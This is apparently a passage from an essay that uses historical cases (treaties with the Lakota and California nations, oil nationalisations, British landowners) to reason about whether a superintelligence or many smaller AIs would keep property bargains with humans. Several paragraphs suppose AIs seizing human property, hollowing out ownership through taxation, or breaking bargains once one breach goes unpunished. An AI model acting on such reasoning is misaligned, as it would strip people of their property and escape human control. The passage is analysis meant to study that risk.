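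The Black Hills of Dakota show how a discovery can raise the value of land that a treaty already protects. The United States reserved the hills for the Lakotas in 1868. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and miners followed. The Lakotas surrendered the hills in 1877, in what the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains cites as a notable case of manipulation.

In 1851, after gold had been found in California, more than a hundred Indian nations there signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that the reservations contained mineral land, and that the whole army couldn't have kept white miners out once digging there became profitable. Even a government that wants to honour a bargain may be unable to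 make its own people keep it.

Over the century, every variable in the test moved against the Indian nations. Settlers and miners raised D, the country needed allies less, and a larger army lowered K. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, or nearly 3% a year. Because these changes came together, the timing alone can't show how much each one mattered. But the treaty terms turned harsh while the nations, though much less powerful than before, still held a large part of the continent and so had a great deal to lose.

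The US government repeatedly reduced Native American reservations even after the tribes had little left, and by 1900 the land in some present-day counties had been subject to five separate treaties, statutes or orders. This counts against the idea that a rich party stops bothering with a poor one. However, a reservation that was trivial to the national economy could still be worth a fortune to the settlers next to it. A superintelligence acting as one party would compare human property with its own enormous wealth, while a crowd of smaller AIs might behave more like the settlers.

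### Oil companies and their host governments

In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, discussed earlier, the party that ends up weaker starts out strong. Before an oil company drills, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the wells and pipelines exist, the company can't move them, and the government can raise taxes or seize the field. The company's past investment has become part of D, and only its future investment and skill still count towards B. *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”* describes this pattern in Latin America, where expropriation became more likely after a period of successful investment.

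The price of oil also affects when governments break these bargains. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied the industry around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Both results hold within individual countries over time, so they don't merely reflect lasting differences between countries.

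They count 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002 in a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the work. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs, and almost none took place when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Oil then rose from $10 a barrel in 1998 to above $100 ten years later, according to the Baker Institute's *Is Resource Nationalism Fading in Latin America?*. During that rise, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned investments worth billions in Venezuela, and Shell had to sell control of a large Russian field to the state gas company, Gazprom.

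A government can take more of a field's earnings by raising taxes, whereas seizing the field tends to reduce what there is to share, because state companies usually produce less efficiently. Suppose a field earns 100 in a normal year and the government takes 60 in tax. If the government seizes the field, it also gets the company's 40 this year, but from next year the field earns only 55 under state management. The government gains 40 and then loses 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth 50, so it leaves the company alone. If the price triples for one year, the company's share becomes 120, and the government does better by seizing the field. If the price triples permanently, the yearly loss also triples, to 15. Those losses are worth 150, which is more than the 120 it would gain, so the government again leaves the company alone.

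In the one-year boom, the government could avoid this by raising its tax to 85%. The company would then keep 45, which is less than the 50 the government would lose by seizing the field. Guriev and colleagues explain that such a deal is hard to rely on because the government is both a party to the contract and the only authority that could enforce it. The company therefore has no guarantee that the tax will fall again when the price does. Checks on the government help by making its promises more believable. The study measures these checks by the constraints on a country's leader and the country's level of democracy.

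There is less evidence on price than the 73 nationalisations suggest, because the world oil price is much the same for every country in a given year. The data therefore contain only a few separate booms, and the largest coincided with a fall in K. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) describes how oil-consuming countries used to protect their companies by force. After Iran's prime minister, Mossadegh, challenged the British oil company there, the CIA and British intelligence backed the coup that removed him in 1953. Such protection faded between 1968 and 1973. When oil exporters imposed an embargo on the United States in 1973, there was no military response.

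Nationalisations also became much rarer after 1975, although oil prices didn't come down until the 1980s. This may be because governments had already taken many of the most valuable fields. Expropriation returned with high prices in the 2000s, which is better evidence for the effect of price because the old military threat had gone long before.

In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) studied 65 oil producers from 1945 to 2005, counting a nationalisation when a country set up a national oil company. He found that high oil prices, weak constraints on leaders and recent nationalisations elsewhere all made nationalisation more likely. He attributes the last effect to a lower risk of retaliation once other countries have gone first. Similarly, if many AIs have bargains with humans, one unpunished breach could lower the penalty the other AIs expect for breaking theirs.

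Iran doesn't fit the pattern, because it nationalised its oil in 1951, when prices were low and its leaders faced fairly strong constraints for a non-democracy. Mahdavi attributes this to Britain taking much more of the profit than Iran. Saudi Arabia and the United States shared profits almost equally over the same period, and Saudi Arabia didn't nationalise until 1974. Two countries aren't enough to establish the point, and his wider evidence for it is weaker than for his other findings. Still, the test doesn't account for an Iranian leader's sense of unfairness, and it's unclear whether a superintelligence would have anything like it.

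Expropriation was rare even at its peak. Paltseva and colleagues cite a finding that governments in developing countries expropriated less than 5% of all foreign-owned firms between 1960 and 1976. It was much more common in the oil industry, and Mahdavi reports that by 2012 national oil companies controlled between 73% and 95% of the world's reserves. An oilfield is valuable, and its owner can't protect it by moving it elsewhere.

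Companies could still delay what they gave the government. Paltseva and colleagues followed 2,620 oil and gas projects that the seven largest international companies owned or operated in 49 countries. Investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The delay appeared only around 1968 to 1973, as military protection faded, and it disappeared after a company and a government had dealt with each other for about 20 years. Thomas and Worrall's model predicts this pattern if companies use the promise of later taxes to protect their fields. The researchers estimate that the delay lowers a project's value by about 8% at an interest rate of 10%. Humans could protect their property this way only if they, like the companies, still had something valuable to withhold.

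In the oil case, D rose with the oil price and with every well the companies drilled, while K fell as the companies' home countries stopped using force. B was still substantial, because the companies could run the seized fields better than the governments could. Growth had less to do with the seizures, because the governments became strong by gaining control over their own territory, and their economies didn't have to outgrow the companies.

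### Landowners in industrialising Britain

The blogger Beren compares humans who own capital in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Landowners began with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, violently in some countries but peacefully in many others, most famously Britain.

Beren attributes the decline to landowners owning little of the new wealth, not to theft. That wealth came from factories, mines and railways, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners had few chances to buy a share. Landlords also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not what it was worth to a factory, so they couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site. Even if established owners lose only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round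 of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds, and they reach that point sooner when faster growth shortens the rounds.

Landowners are the closest of these examples to Hanson's retirees, who would live on what they own. Landowners who did little except collect rent had almost no B. Their holdings may well have gained value as towns and factories spread, even while their share of national wealth fell. If K had also been close to zero, the test would predict that someone would take their land.

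Several things could have kept K high. Any law confiscating estates had to pass through a Parliament that landowners dominated for much of the period. The law that protected estates also protected factories, and industrialists who had bought land or married into landed families would themselves have lost from confiscation. Beren's account supports only the importance of political control, and the peaceful outcome alone doesn't show how much the other protections mattered. Political control is also the protection humans could least count on with a superintelligence. Beren expects human political power to outlast human economic power, but in a scenario where AIs develop gradually and peacefully.

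A group that declines peacefully can still lose much of its wealth. Once landowners lose control of the legislature, it can tax their rents and inheritances while leaving them the legal owners of their land. Suppose a family pays 40% of its estate in tax at each death, and the estate passes to a new owner every thirty years. The tax is equivalent to giving up about 1.7% of the estate a year. If the estate doesn't grow, the family keeps about 22% of it after three deaths. A superintelligence could likewise respect human ownership on paper and still take most of the property's value.

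### How far the comparisons reach

The stronger parties in these cases were all human, and they often needed something from people outside the bargain. A government that seized an oilfield still wanted buyers for its oil and might want foreign investors again. A superintelligence without rivals might not need to trade with anyone or keep a good reputation.

Shared institutions had mixed effects. Constraints on leaders seem to have protected oil companies, but the change in who negotiated with Indian nations made little difference. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead. Elections didn't help the Cherokees either, because the settlers who wanted their land could vote and most Cherokees couldn't. Both examples support the earlier point that a law protects the weaker party only if somebody with power enforces it.

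An AI economy could also grow much faster than the settler population of the United States, which took ninety years to grow nearly thirteenfold. At 30% a year, an AI economy would grow that much in under ten years. Indian nations couldn't stop the shift in power even though they could foresee some of it, and humans might have much less time to find allies, move their property or negotiate a binding promise.

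Because growth was slower in these cases, they also hardly test the effect of a high discount rate, which would give an AI more reason to immediately seize any prize that wasn't growing.
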